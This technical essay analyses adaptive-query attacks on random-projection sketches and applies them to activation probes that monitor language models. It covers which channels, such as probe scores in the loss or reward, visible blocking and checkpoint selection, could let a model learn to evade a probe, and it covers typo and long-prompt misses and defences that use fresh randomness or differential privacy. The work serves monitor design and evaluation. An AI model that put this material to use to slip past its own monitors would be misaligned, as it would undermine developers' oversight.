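The task is again to say whether ‖v‖ is at most L or at least U, where U/L exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to α. Take any matrix with k rows and n > 40k, any α between 0 and 1 and any target fraction below one half. With probability at least 0.9, the querier obtains a round of consecutive queries, their number proportional to k, in which at least the target fraction of the answers are wrong. The total number of queries is

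O( k + α²k² log(2 + α²k) ).

If the responder returns numerical estimates, an answer counts as wrong when its relative error is of order α. No attack could guarantee wrong answers more than half the time, because a responder that answers by tossing a coin is right about half the time.

At constant accuracy and leaving out constant factors, the results compare as follows.

| Result | Sketch and responder | Guaranteed failure | Queries | Rounds |
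|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and Woodruff | Any linear sketch; rule fixed within a round | Constant error rate | Polynomial in k, high degree | About k |
| Cohen and colleagues | CountSketch or AMS; any correct responder | One input with a misleading sketch | ℓ² | 1 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Any linear sketch with n of order k² or more; informed responder | Many wrong answers, or one input that defeats the best estimator | k² log²k | 1 |
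| Cohen and Stemmer | Any linear sketch with n > 40k; informed responder | A round with nearly half the answers wrong | k² log k | k log k |

### Why accurate answers reveal a direction

Cohen and Stemmer also use queries of the form w·e_h + c·u, where u is Gaussian noise on m = 40k other coordinates. Its total variance is always 1 and is spread over enough directions that ‖u‖² stays close to 1. The query's squared length is therefore close to w² + c², so the correct answer depends on w.

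Let z* be the shortest noise vector with the same sketch as e_h, so e_h − z* lies in the null space of A. A noise component c·z* changes the sketch exactly as increasing the signal by c would. If the noise has equal variance in all directions, c has variance 1/(m‖z*‖²). For a random h, this variance is at least 1/(40k) with probability at least 95%, unless column h of A is zero, in which case the sketch contains no information about the signal.

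Everything the sketch reveals about w is contained in one number, the best estimate

T = w + X,

where X is normal with mean 0 and some variance s². Let f(w) be the average answer, counted as −1 or +1, when the signal is w. A standard identity for normal variables gives

average of (answer × X) = s² f′(w).

A responder that is mostly right has f near −1 for small signals and near +1 for large ones. So f rises by nearly 2 over a range whose width is proportional to α, and the product of the answer and X, averaged over that range, is of order s²/α. The responder can't make this average zero without losing accuracy.

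The distribution of w matters because a responder could reverse its answers at the edges of the range. If w rarely falls there, these reversals add few errors but cancel much of the correlation. When the density of w falls off linearly on both sides, a responder can reveal almost nothing by answering a quarter of the queries wrongly. Cohen and Stemmer use a density that falls off exponentially, which raises the guaranteed share of wrong answers to nearly one half.

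The querier never sees X, but it knows the noise it generated, and X is a linear function of that noise. As in the earlier attacks, the querier multiplies each noise vector by the corresponding answer and adds up the results. The sum drifts along the hidden direction that produces X.

How clearly the sum reveals the hidden direction depends on the responder. If the responder computes T and then rounds it, clips it or adds fresh noise, the part of the querier's noise at right angles to the hidden direction has no influence on the answers. Its contributions average out, and the sum points along the hidden direction. The querier then shifts noise variance into that direction, and s² grows by at least a quarter from one round to the next. Against such responders, the attack needs only O(k + α²k²) queries in O(log(2 + α²k)) rounds. Cohen and Stemmer use them to model a developer who keeps refitting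 a predictor on top of a fixed compression layer.

A responder can do somewhat better if its answers also depend on parts of the sketch that are irrelevant to the signal. This adds decoy directions to the sum, so the querier can no longer recover the hidden direction directly from it. The general attack still works, but it takes many more rounds, and its proven query bound is larger by a logarithmic factor.

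### Why a bad round must come

After each round, the querier, which knows every w, counts that round's wrong answers. If there are enough, it stops. Otherwise, it uses the signed sum to change the noise's covariance matrix Σ, which gives the noise's variance in each direction.

Some covariance matrices would defeat every responder. One of them, Σ*, puts a share λ of the variance, proportional to α², in the direction of z* and spreads the rest evenly. With this noise, the sketches of inputs with small and large signals overlap so much that no rule can tell them apart reliably. The querier can't compute Σ* because it doesn't know A. The proof shows that Σ nevertheless approaches it, as measured by the relative entropy

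D = tr( Σ* (log Σ* − log Σ) ),

which is zero when the two matrices are equal and positive otherwise.

D starts at no more than λ log(mλ). Even with the decoys, each round with few errors has at least an even chance of lowering D by more than 7q, where q is between 1/(2m) and 1/m. Otherwise, D rises by less than ⅔q. Since D can't fall below zero, with high probability the responder can get through at most about mλ log(mλ) rounds without many errors. This is of order α²k log(α²k), and each round uses a number of queries proportional to k, so multiplying the two gives the second term of the bound.

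The querier doesn't have to reach Σ*. If the responder gives many wrong answers on an easier distribution, the attack ends sooner. The responder can't stay accurate until the end, because its accurate answers move Σ towards Σ*.

### Coarser answers last longer

The bound depends heavily on α, the accuracy the responder must maintain. If k = 10,000 and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound α²k² is 25 million at α = 0.5 and 1 million at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01 it is 10,000, the same as k.

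In the last case, α = 1/√k, so the random error of the sketch is about as large as the difference the responder has to detect, and evenly spread noise already makes the task hard. The querier needs about k queries and a constant number of rounds. At larger α, the querier first has to find a direction in which to concentrate the noise. It also learns less from each answer, because fewer inputs are close enough to the threshold for X to determine the answer.

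Cohen and Stemmer show that this advantage of coarse answers is real, and not a result of weakness in their attack. For a random Gaussian matrix, they construct a responder that adds noise of order α to its estimate of the signal. It withstands on the order of α²k² queries from a broad signal-plus-noise family, as long as α is at least a constant times 1/√k. The responder needs to know only the mean and covariance of the noise in the queries.

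Coarseness here means how much error a user of the monitor can tolerate. Shorter answers alone don't protect the monitor, since the attack works with one bit per query. Even with yes-or-no outputs, α is small if the monitor has to be right just above and just below a sharp threshold, and large if there is a wide band in which either answer is acceptable. If the bounds are a guide, widening the band from 10% to 100% of the lower threshold would let the monitor withstand about 100 times as many queries.

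### The constants at a width of 4,096

The theorem requires n > 40k, so at a width of 4,096 it covers sketches of up to 102 rows. That includes a projection to 64 numbers, but a projection to 128, the size used in *LOCKR*, would need a width above 5,120. Hardt and Woodruff's theorem does cover the 128-number projection, but with a far larger query count.

Except at very small α, where one round is enough, the proof uses at least 48m = 1,920k queries per round. For k = 64, that is 122,880 queries per round, or 30 times k². If the responder lasts as long as the proof allows at constant accuracy, there are about 18,400 rounds and 2.3 billion queries in total, about 550,000 times k².

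The theorem guarantees only errors of a few millionths of the vector's length or less, because the proof's explicit constants require α to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁶. For any larger α, the proof runs the attack at that limit. Errors this small would affect a monitor with a threshold only on inputs that lie almost exactly at the threshold.

Cohen and Stemmer did not try to optimise the constants, so these numbers describe the proof and give little indication of how many queries an attack would need in practice. They do not show that a 64-row monitor can safely answer 122,880 queries. For a naive responder, the calculation at the start of this section gives a substantial error after about 100 queries, and the experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues also went much better for the querier than their theorem predicts. The constant in front of k² could be large or small, so k² = 4,096 should not be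 read as the number of queries at which a monitor fails.

The theorem does show that, at a fixed accuracy, doubling the number of rows lets the projection withstand at most about four times as many queries, and no choice of matrix or answering rule can improve on that by more than a logarithmic factor. To find out how many queries a particular monitor can withstand, a developer would have to run the attack against it.

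### What remains open

The theorem is about estimating length. Cohen and Stemmer leave open whether equally sharp bounds hold for other tasks, such as estimating other p-norms, for which Hardt and Woodruff's argument gives only a polynomial query count. Detecting harmful intent is even further from the theorem's setting, because harmful intent has no exact definition in terms of the input vector.

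The theorem also requires the summary to be linear and fixed, so it does not cover TOPLOC's fingerprints or a system that replaces its projection during use. There is some evidence that the quadratic limit extends beyond linear maps. In *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier*, Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer (2025) report attacks with about k² queries on nearly all mergeable sketches for counting distinct elements, including widely used non-linear ones. They also show that for one of these sketches, the limit can apply to the number of queries that share an element rather than to the total number of queries.

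The remaining question about length estimation is how many queries a stateless responder can withstand, meaning one whose answers depend only on the current query and fresh randomness. If such a responder also knows nothing about the distribution of the queries, the best known guarantee covers about α⁴k² queries, while the attack needs about α²k², which is 100 times as many at α = 0.1. A responder that records earlier queries can withstand α²k² queries, but the proof requires k to be at least of order 1/α⁴. At α = 0.1 this is 10,000 rows before constants, more than the full width of a model with n = 4,096.

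The difference matters for any service that runs many copies of a monitor in parallel. A stateless responder's guarantee applies to the total number of queries across all copies, while the guarantee for a responder with memory holds only if one copy handles every query in sequence.

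## Which assumptions hold for activation probes on language models

In the theorems, a single querier chooses the inputs, sees the answers and remembers them. With a language model, these roles are split among a user who writes the prompt, weights that turn it into activations, and a training process that may change the weights. Whether an assumption holds depends on which of these we treat as the querier.

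| Assumption | User writing prompts | Model in use, weights fixed | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any vector can be an input | No, only activations that some text produces | No | Closer, because the weights can change |
| Every query gets an answer | Only if blocking is visible | Usually not | Yes, if the score enters the loss or reward |
| The querier remembers past answers | Yes | Only within its context | Yes, in the weights |
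| The projection stays fixed | Until developers retrain the probe | Until developers retrain the probe | Usually, within one training run |
| The task is to estimate length | No | No | No |

### Activations are not free vectors

Cohen and Stemmer's querier can submit any vector on 40k + 1 coordinates. It must also know exactly what it submitted, because the attack adds up the querier's own noise vectors. A language model's user controls only text, and can see the resulting activations only if the model is open.

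Editing a prompt gives only coarse control over activations. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) mistyped single letters in prompts to three models and found that the activation at the affected token turned by 43° to 56° on average. For comparison, the last-token activations of two different prompts in Llama-3.1-8B are about 35° apart. A one-letter edit therefore moves an activation a long way in a direction that the person typing doesn't control, but the attack in the theorem needs independent steps in 40 directions for every row of the projection.

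Real activations also seem to use few of the available dimensions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in Llama-3.3-70B. The variance of their data was concentrated in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. To see what this could mean for the theorem, suppose that every activation the querier can produce lies in a subspace of d dimensions. Then x = Bc, where the columns of B are d perpendicular unit vectors, and

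‖x‖ = ‖c‖ and Ax = (AB)c.

The responder effectively has a sketch AB with k rows and d columns, so the theorem needs d > 40k. With d = 100, it covers sketches of at most two rows. A 64-row projection would need at least 2,561 dimensions. If d were no larger than k, a typical random projection would lose no information.

Real activations don't lie exactly in such a subspace, because they also vary a little in the remaining directions. Ordinary traffic also covers more topics than true and false statements, and presumably spans more dimensions. For a linear probe, which has one row, the theorem requires only 41 dimensions. Dimension is therefore a real obstacle to applying the theorem to wide random projections, but a much smaller one for probes.

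### Who gets answers and who remembers them

In the system that Kramár and colleagues built for Google's Gemini models, a probe score above the threshold can trigger a mitigation that keeps the model from answering as usual. A user who notices learns one bit about the score. The researchers also tested a two-stage version in which low scores pass, high scores count as harmful, and a language model judges the requests in between (about 8% of requests in one configuration). This version hides some of the probe's most informative answers, because the theorem's querier learns most from inputs close to the threshold, and the visible verdict on those inputs comes from the language model.

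A model in use has no record of a monitor's earlier verdicts unless something puts one in its context, such as notes saved from past conversations. Users can keep records, and training accumulates them automatically. Cohen and Stemmer point out that their attack works much like known attacks on trained classifiers. It multiplies each random perturbation by the answer it received, then averages the results. Reinforcement learning similarly samples outputs, computes the weight change that would make each one more likely, multiplies that change by the output's reward, and adds up the results. If a monitor's score is part of the reward, information about the monitor builds up in the weights even if nobody intends it. This resemblance does not prove that reinforcement learning would reproduce the attack, because its perturbations are not Gaussian steps in the activation.

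Memory may matter less for users than it does in the theory. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests to test their classifiers. Rewriting each request repeatedly, with feedback on whether earlier attempts had succeeded, did not work significantly better than rewriting it once without feedback.

### Retraining the classifier but not the projection

Retraining a probe on full activations gives it a new direction w, so the projection does not stay fixed. But if the new examples resemble the old ones, the new w will probably be close to the old one. Other monitors first project activations onto fixed random directions, for example 64 of them, and then apply a classifier. Retraining that classifier does not change the null space of the projection.

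Cohen and Stemmer have this arrangement in mind for the more efficient version of their attack. They mention LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, as an example, provided those weights come after the compression. The more efficient attack requires the monitor's answers to depend only on the best estimate of the signal from the sketch, as the best possible predictor's answers do.

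Cohen and Stemmer describe a querier searching for a distribution of inputs on which the fixed layer has lost essential information. The predictor's accurate answers guide the search, and refitting restores the accuracy needed for the next step. They call this model idealised. A classifier fitted to real data only approximates the best predictor, and they leave open how close it must come for their more query-efficient attack to work. Their general attack, which takes a roughly quadratic number of queries, doesn't need a near-optimal predictor, but both attacks apply to length estimation.

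### A task without an exact answer

The assumption about the task fails most clearly. A probe that gives two activations the same score is certain to misclassify one only if one is harmful and the other harmless, which depends on the text and on what the model does next. Length can even be irrelevant. In David and colleagues' experiments, typos changed the direction of activations but left their length nearly unchanged, so a monitor that estimated length perfectly would have detected almost none of the change.

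Trained probes also lack the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma's guarantee of accuracy on any vector fixed in advance, a guarantee that adaptive queries can break. Developers fit a probe to some examples and then measure its accuracy on others. It will probably fail on some inputs, even inputs that nobody chose adaptively.

The direction of a linear probe is still easy to find when its inputs can be chosen freely and its scores are exact. For activations of width n, the score w·x + b has n + 1 unknowns, so 4,097 exact scores are enough to solve for w and b when the width is 4,096.

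### How a verdict can reach a model

A model can learn from a monitor how to avoid it only if the monitor's verdicts affect the model in some way. The table lists possible channels for this influence, ordered from most to least revealing in typical use.

| Channel | What it reveals | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score in the training loss | The whole direction w, at every step | The weights |
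| Probe score as reward | One number per sampled output | The weights |
| Visible blocking | About one bit per request | The user, and the weights if developers train on the transcripts |
| Selection among m checkpoints | At most log₂ m bits per choice | The weights, through the choice |
| Written description of the monitor | The design, usually without w | Readers, and models trained on the text |
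| Silent log | Nothing | Nowhere |

Putting the probe's score in the loss gives training white-box access to the probe. The score is w·x + b, where x is the activation, so its derivative with respect to x is w, and training doesn't need to search for a direction that lowers it. Backpropagation carries this derivative through the earlier layers to compute the weight changes that would lower the score. Training therefore avoids much of the difficulty a user has in finding a text that lowers the score.

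A reward gives the size of the score but not the direction that would lower it, so training has to find that direction by trying many outputs. Visible blocking hides even the size and reveals only one bit, whether the score crossed the threshold. A system that stops an answer partway reveals somewhat more, because the stopping point shows roughly where the score crossed the threshold. If the system could have stopped after any of 1,000 tokens, the stopping point reveals up to 10 bits.

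Choosing the least-flagged of eight checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) conveys at most 3 bits. Twenty such choices convey at most 60 bits, far fewer than blocking reveals across 10,000 requests. But selection can mislead developers even when the model learns nothing from it. If the flag rates of eight checkpoints differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution, the lowest will on average be 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen checkpoint will look safer than it is.

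Written descriptions of a probe are the hardest to place in the table. A description that included the probe's weights would amount to white-box access. Most give the type of classifier and its known weaknesses, as Kramár and colleagues' paper does, and later models may train on that text. A silent log reveals nothing unless someone acts on it in a way that the user can notice or that affects training. If developers train a model on the transcripts it flagged, the log belongs higher in the table.

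### Whether behaviour can do without the probe's direction

To lower the probe's score and keep the behaviour, a training process that has the probe's direction w must reduce the component of the activation x along w while the later layers go on computing the same thing. Real models fall between two extremes. If the later layers decided whether to carry out a harmful request from w·x alone, this would be impossible, and changing the rest of the activation would not help. If they made no use of w·x, the training process could lower the score without affecting the behaviour.

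*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares the direction that best detects a concept with the direction that best changes behaviour when added to the activation, which is called steering. It tests truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The paper holds side effects on unrelated text constant, so that no direction could steer better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer than the best detection direction to the mean difference, Δμ, which is the vector from the average activation without the concept to the average with it.

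The best linear probe's direction can differ from the mean difference because the probe gives less weight to noisier coordinates. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and the variance within each group is 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The best probe then gives the first coordinate a ninth of the weight it gives the second, so its direction is about 39° away from the mean difference.

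The probe can still detect steering. For the directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared, w·Δμ is always positive, so a push along the mean difference raises the score. In the example, the component of the push at right angles to w has 62% of the push's length. If that component alone were enough to change behaviour, the probe would miss the change. Their result doesn't show whether it is enough, because none of the directions they compared is at right angles to w.

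In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true, and examined a probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. They ranked its 16,384 features once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how strongly each affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

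They then subtracted features from the activation and let the model continue. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists reversed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 reversed 27%. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. The probe's score shifted by 24% when they removed the probe-only features, but by only 5% when they removed the shared ones. So some of what determines the answer contributes little to the score, and an intervention can change the answer without moving the score much. When they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap in reversals was smaller, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Nearly all the reversals went from "true" to "false", whatever the facts were. The experiment did not test whether the model could keep a particular behaviour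 while lowering the score.

Ying and colleagues also found that directions that detect truth in one kind of statement, such as definitions or logic, steered the model better than a direction that works for all kinds. Steering along the general direction made the answers slightly worse. Developers want monitoring probes that generalise, but the model may hardly use the direction that does.

### How many directions carry one concept

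Concept erasure tests whether a concept occupies only one direction by removing directions from the activations and training new probes on what remains. If the concept occupied only one direction, the new probes would find nothing once that direction was removed. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, projects the activations onto its null space, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than chance. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes a property's directions and measures how the model's behaviour changes. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not reflect how important the property is for the model's task. Newer methods remove as little as possible. LEACE (2023), for example, can hide a yes-or-no label from every linear classifier by removing a single direction.

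INLP can find many directions. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments that language models had written on request. It found about 20 directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models. But the count depends on the erasure method. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how five models represent whether their answers are correct, used both INLP and RLACE, a method from 2022. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Removing one direction with RLACE reduced AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51, while after 32 rounds of INLP it was still between 0.58 and 0.75.

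Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, proved that an INLP count is not a property of the concept itself. In their example, S and N are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of S, and the activation has two entries,

x = (S + aN, N).

The best probe is w = (1, −a), because then w·x = S. If a = 0, projecting out w leaves only N, so new classifiers perform at chance and INLP removes only one direction. If a = 1, projecting out w leaves something proportional to S + 2N. A new classifier can still guess the label correctly about 65% of the time, so INLP removes a second direction. The number of directions removed differs even though both versions of x contain the same information and one number determines the label in each.

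The example also shows why the number of INLP directions is poor evidence about how many ways a model can evade a probe. With a = 1, the original probe still computes S exactly, so no activation with a positive S can get a negative score. The second direction is a noisy copy of the concept and doesn't help a model hide the concept from that probe. Removing many directions can also cause damage unrelated to the concept. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) controls for this by comparing a 20-direction INLP erasure with the removal of 20 random directions.

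Other results do suggest that a linear probe on a single layer can miss information the model still holds. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent from a model of astronomical data. One attention sub-layer later, a new linear probe explained 90.9% of the variance in that measure, against 91.2% without the erasure. The sub-layer had rebuilt the measure from information that no linear probe could find at the point of erasure. If language models can do the same, a concept could be absent from a monitored layer in linear form and still affect the output. The same erasure also worsened predictions of redshift, but these recovered only about half of that loss by the end of the encoder.

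### Misses that need no adversary

Probes also miss a lot when nothing is trying to evade them. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. For each design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They set thresholds by weighting a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. To test the probes on long prompts, they placed harmful requests before, after or within large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

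| Probe | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | False positives, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within short windows (the selected probe) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but in a long prompt even a large weight can be too small. Suppose one token reveals the attack and gets about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the weight of any other. That token has 96% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 2.4% in a 900,000-token prompt. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, so more text elsewhere doesn't dilute the signal. Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it made training 22 times as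 expensive. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged the same requests by reading them, also did worse on long prompts, missing 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones.

David and colleagues tested how ordinary typing errors affect a linear probe that separates malicious user messages from harmless ones. The probe used Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token of each message, and the messages came from 29 public datasets. The researchers added errors such as a mistyped letter, a misplaced capital or a wrong punctuation mark, with an average of 3.3 character edits per message. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of malicious messages detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Another language model compared the responses to clean and mistyped prompts, including some with far more typos, and judged that the typos preserved the intent in about 95% of cases.

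A typo mostly affects the activations near it. About ten tokens later, the activations have rotated less than 15% as much as at the typo itself. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore vulnerable to typos near the end of a message, while probes that combine all the tokens lost at most half a percentage point. Adding typos to the training data reduced the last-token probe's loss from 12 points to 3.7. Appending about 30 fixed tokens and reading the activation after them reduced it to 0.6. When the researchers put a typo in every second word, however, even the best probe that combines all tokens lost almost 4 points.

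Changing the dataset hurt the probes more than typos did. When David and colleagues trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out, accuracy fell from above 99% to between 77% and 81%, depending on the type of probe, even without typos. On the left-out datasets that contained both malicious and benign messages, the last-token probe caught only 39% of malicious messages at a 1% false positive rate.

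A probe can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Graphics processors may change the order depending on how many requests they handle at once. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models and compared their verdicts across batch sizes and number formats.

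At the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% did, mostly because tiny rounding differences sometimes changed a word in the model's output, and the text then continued differently. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched. With 32-bit numbers, varying only the batch size changed none of the 201,960 verdicts. Sentiment and spam are easy tasks with clear margins, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they have to work at low false positive rates on harder cases.

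### When a miss counts as evasion

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier experiments showing that a language model's activations can evade safety probes while its harmful capabilities remain. To call a particular miss evasion, one must also show that it would not have happened anyway. For example, a linear probe's 99% miss rate on long attacks is not, by itself, evidence that the model is hiding anything.

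A drop in detection after training does not by itself show that a model has learned to evade a probe. Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, before the training that turns them into assistants, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the finished assistants. The models' training did not involve these probes, so the drop could not have been a response to them. A probe trained on all the kinds of lying together worked well, so the assistants' activations still contained the information needed to detect the lies.

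The direction of the errors helps to rule out numerical noise. Evasion should mostly turn detections into misses, whereas the changed verdicts that Khatri counted at the twentieth token were split almost evenly, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other. But typos also have a lopsided effect. David and colleagues found that they pushed malicious messages below the threshold more readily than harmless ones above it.

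A better test would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one receives the monitor's verdicts, and then compare how often the monitor misses each copy on the same harmful prompts. Both copies would also have to perform the harmful task equally well, because a copy that has stopped doing it gives the monitor nothing to detect. If the monitor misses 14% of cases for the copy without verdicts and 17% for the other, the test needs about 1,200 prompts for the difference to be twice its standard error, or fewer if the monitor tends to miss both copies on the same prompts.

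The comparison should also cover individual prompts. In Khatri's data, overall accuracy at the twentieth token differed by only 0.31 percentage points between runs, although 2.8% of verdicts changed, because most of the changes cancelled out. A model could likewise learn to avoid detection on a few kinds of request with little change in average accuracy, if the probe improved on others. To keep rounding from adding further differences, Khatri suggests running the finished text through the model again with deterministic settings before applying the probe.

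## Fresh randomness and answers that reveal less

A fixed random projection fails under adaptive queries because each answer makes later inputs depend a little more on the projection. A designer can draw new randomness before this dependence builds up, or give answers that reveal less about the current randomness. Most known methods come from streaming algorithms, which keep a short running summary, called a sketch, of data that arrives piece by piece. These methods run many independent copies of an ordinary sketch, each with its own random matrix, so the number of copies is a convenient measure of the resources they use.

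### A new copy for every answer

The simplest defence uses each independent copy of the sketch only once. The querier chooses each input having seen answers only from other copies, so the input is independent of the copy used to answer it. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma then applies just as it does to an input fixed in advance. *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) uses this defence as its baseline. Giving t answers takes t copies, each slightly larger than a sketch for a single answer, because the small chances of failure add up.

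A streaming algorithm has to start all these copies at the beginning, since it can't return to data it has discarded. A monitor with access to the whole activation can instead draw a random matrix, use it once and delete it. With 64 rows and a width of 4,096, this takes 262,144 random signs and about as many additions per activation, but no lasting storage. Monitors that read stored projections or a running summary of a long conversation have to start all their copies at the beginning, as the streaming algorithm does.

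### A new copy only when the answer changes

*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) showed that an algorithm can repeat an answer without using up a copy. Its method, sketch switching, feeds every input to all the copies but reads only one, the active copy. If users will accept a relative error of α, the algorithm repeats its last published value as long as that value is within a factor of 1 ± α/2 of the active copy's estimate. Otherwise it publishes the active copy's estimate, retires that copy and activates the next one.

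A repeated answer reveals that the active copy still roughly agrees with the published value. This is harmless because a querier with a fixed strategy would send a predetermined list of inputs for as long as the answer stayed the same. That list doesn't depend on the active copy's randomness, so the ordinary guarantee for inputs fixed in advance covers all of it. The querier departs from the list only when the published value changes, and the algorithm then retires the copy. Random choices don't help the querier, because some fixed strategy it might end up following does at least as well as the average.

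The number of copies therefore depends on how often the true value can change by more than a small factor, which Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call the flip number. The flip number is small for a total that only grows. If a count rises from 1 to a million and is published as the nearest power of two, the published value changes 20 times, however often people ask for it. Retired copies can also be reused for such totals if they are restarted with new randomness. A restarted copy has missed the earlier data, but the total grows by a factor of about 100/α before that copy is used again, so the missing data hardly matters.

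The same paper's second method keeps only one sketch and makes its chance of failure extremely small. A fixed strategy's inputs depend only on the answers, so each answer sequence leads to at most one input sequence. If the published count rises by one 20 times over a million answers, there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to place those increases. The number of rows grows only with the logarithm of this figure. For a 1% overall chance of failure, one sketch needs about 14 times as many rows as it would for a million inputs fixed in advance, before allowing for the extra accuracy the method requires.

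Both methods fail when the answer can change often. In Woodruff and Zhou's example, a vector alternates between zero and non-zero, so any estimate with a bounded relative error must change every time. A user can likewise force a monitor's verdict to change every time by alternating between harmless and plainly harmful requests.

A monitor that lets most requests through could still use a variant that treats "pass" as the default answer and uses up a copy only when it blocks something. The argument about the list of inputs still applies, with "pass" as the repeated answer. If the service suspends an account after 20 blocks, the monitor needs 20 copies, however many requests pass. The same 20 could serve every account, but only if users don't share what they learn or open new accounts.

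### A private median over many copies

For answers that change often, Hassidim and colleagues read all the copies every time and publish an approximate median of their estimates. They choose it with differential privacy, a standard originally meant to protect people whose records are in a database: changing one record must barely affect the probability of any output. Here the records are the random strings that generate the copies, one string per copy. In symbols, an algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

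Pr[ M(S) ∈ T ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(S′) ∈ T ] + δ

for any two lists of strings S and S′ that differ in one entry and any set T of possible outputs. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, replacing one copy's randomness makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely.

The exact median isn't private, because changing one copy near the middle can move it. A private median uses extra randomness and returns a value near the middle of the list. That value may be off from the middle by a number of places proportional to 1/ε.

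This is why t answers need about √t copies. If each answer is private with parameter ε₀, then t answers together are private with parameter about ε₀√t, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total grows with √t rather than t because each answer can be evidence for or against a given guess about a copy, so much of the evidence cancels. To keep the total constant, ε₀ has to shrink like 1/√t, and the private median may then be off by a constant multiple of √t places. This error is harmless if the number of copies is a larger multiple of √t.

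Hassidim and colleagues also combine privacy with sketch switching. Before each answer, their algorithm counts the copies that disagree with the published value, adds noise to the count, and compares it with a noisy threshold of half the copies. It computes a new median only if the count exceeds the threshold. Rounds that leave the published value unchanged use none of the privacy budget, so the number of copies needed grows with the square root of the number of changes.

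### Why later inputs stay nearly independent

The querier computes its next input, x, from the answers and its own random choices, so x reveals no more about the copies than the answers did. If the answers together are differentially private, so is x.

Now take one copy, i, and imagine rerunning the whole interaction with another copy in its place. By the definition of differential privacy, the probability of any event concerning x grows by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ, when we go from the imagined run back to the real one. Choose the event that copy i would err on x. In the imagined run, copy i played no part in the answers, so it is as good as new. Therefore

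Pr[ copy i errs on x ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ a fresh copy errs on x ] + δ.

Suppose a fresh copy errs at most 10% of the time on any fixed input. With ε = 0.1, a copy that has been in use then errs at most about 11% of the time, no matter how the querier chose x.

This bounds the average error of each copy, but the median is guaranteed to be accurate only if most of the copies are right at once. Hassidim and colleagues prove this with a stronger theorem about differential privacy, which keeps the share of correct copies within 10ε of the share expected among fresh ones. With ε = 0.01, at least 80% of the copies are right at every step with high probability. At least 40% of the estimates lie on each side of the private median, so it must fall within the range of the correct ones.

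Statisticians had already met the same problem in adaptive data analysis, where an analyst asks many questions of one dataset and chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The analyst may eventually find a pattern that exists in the dataset but not in the population it came from. Likewise, a querier that fools a sketch has found an input on which these particular copies err but most new copies would not. Cohen and colleagues made the correspondence explicit in *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* by turning the private-median method into a problem of adaptive data analysis, so that any solution to the second can be used for the first.

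They also used it to refine the accounting in sketches that count distinct elements. Their algorithm records how often each element has contributed to answers and stops using those that have contributed too often. In simulations, this let the sketch handle 12 to 100 times as many queries.

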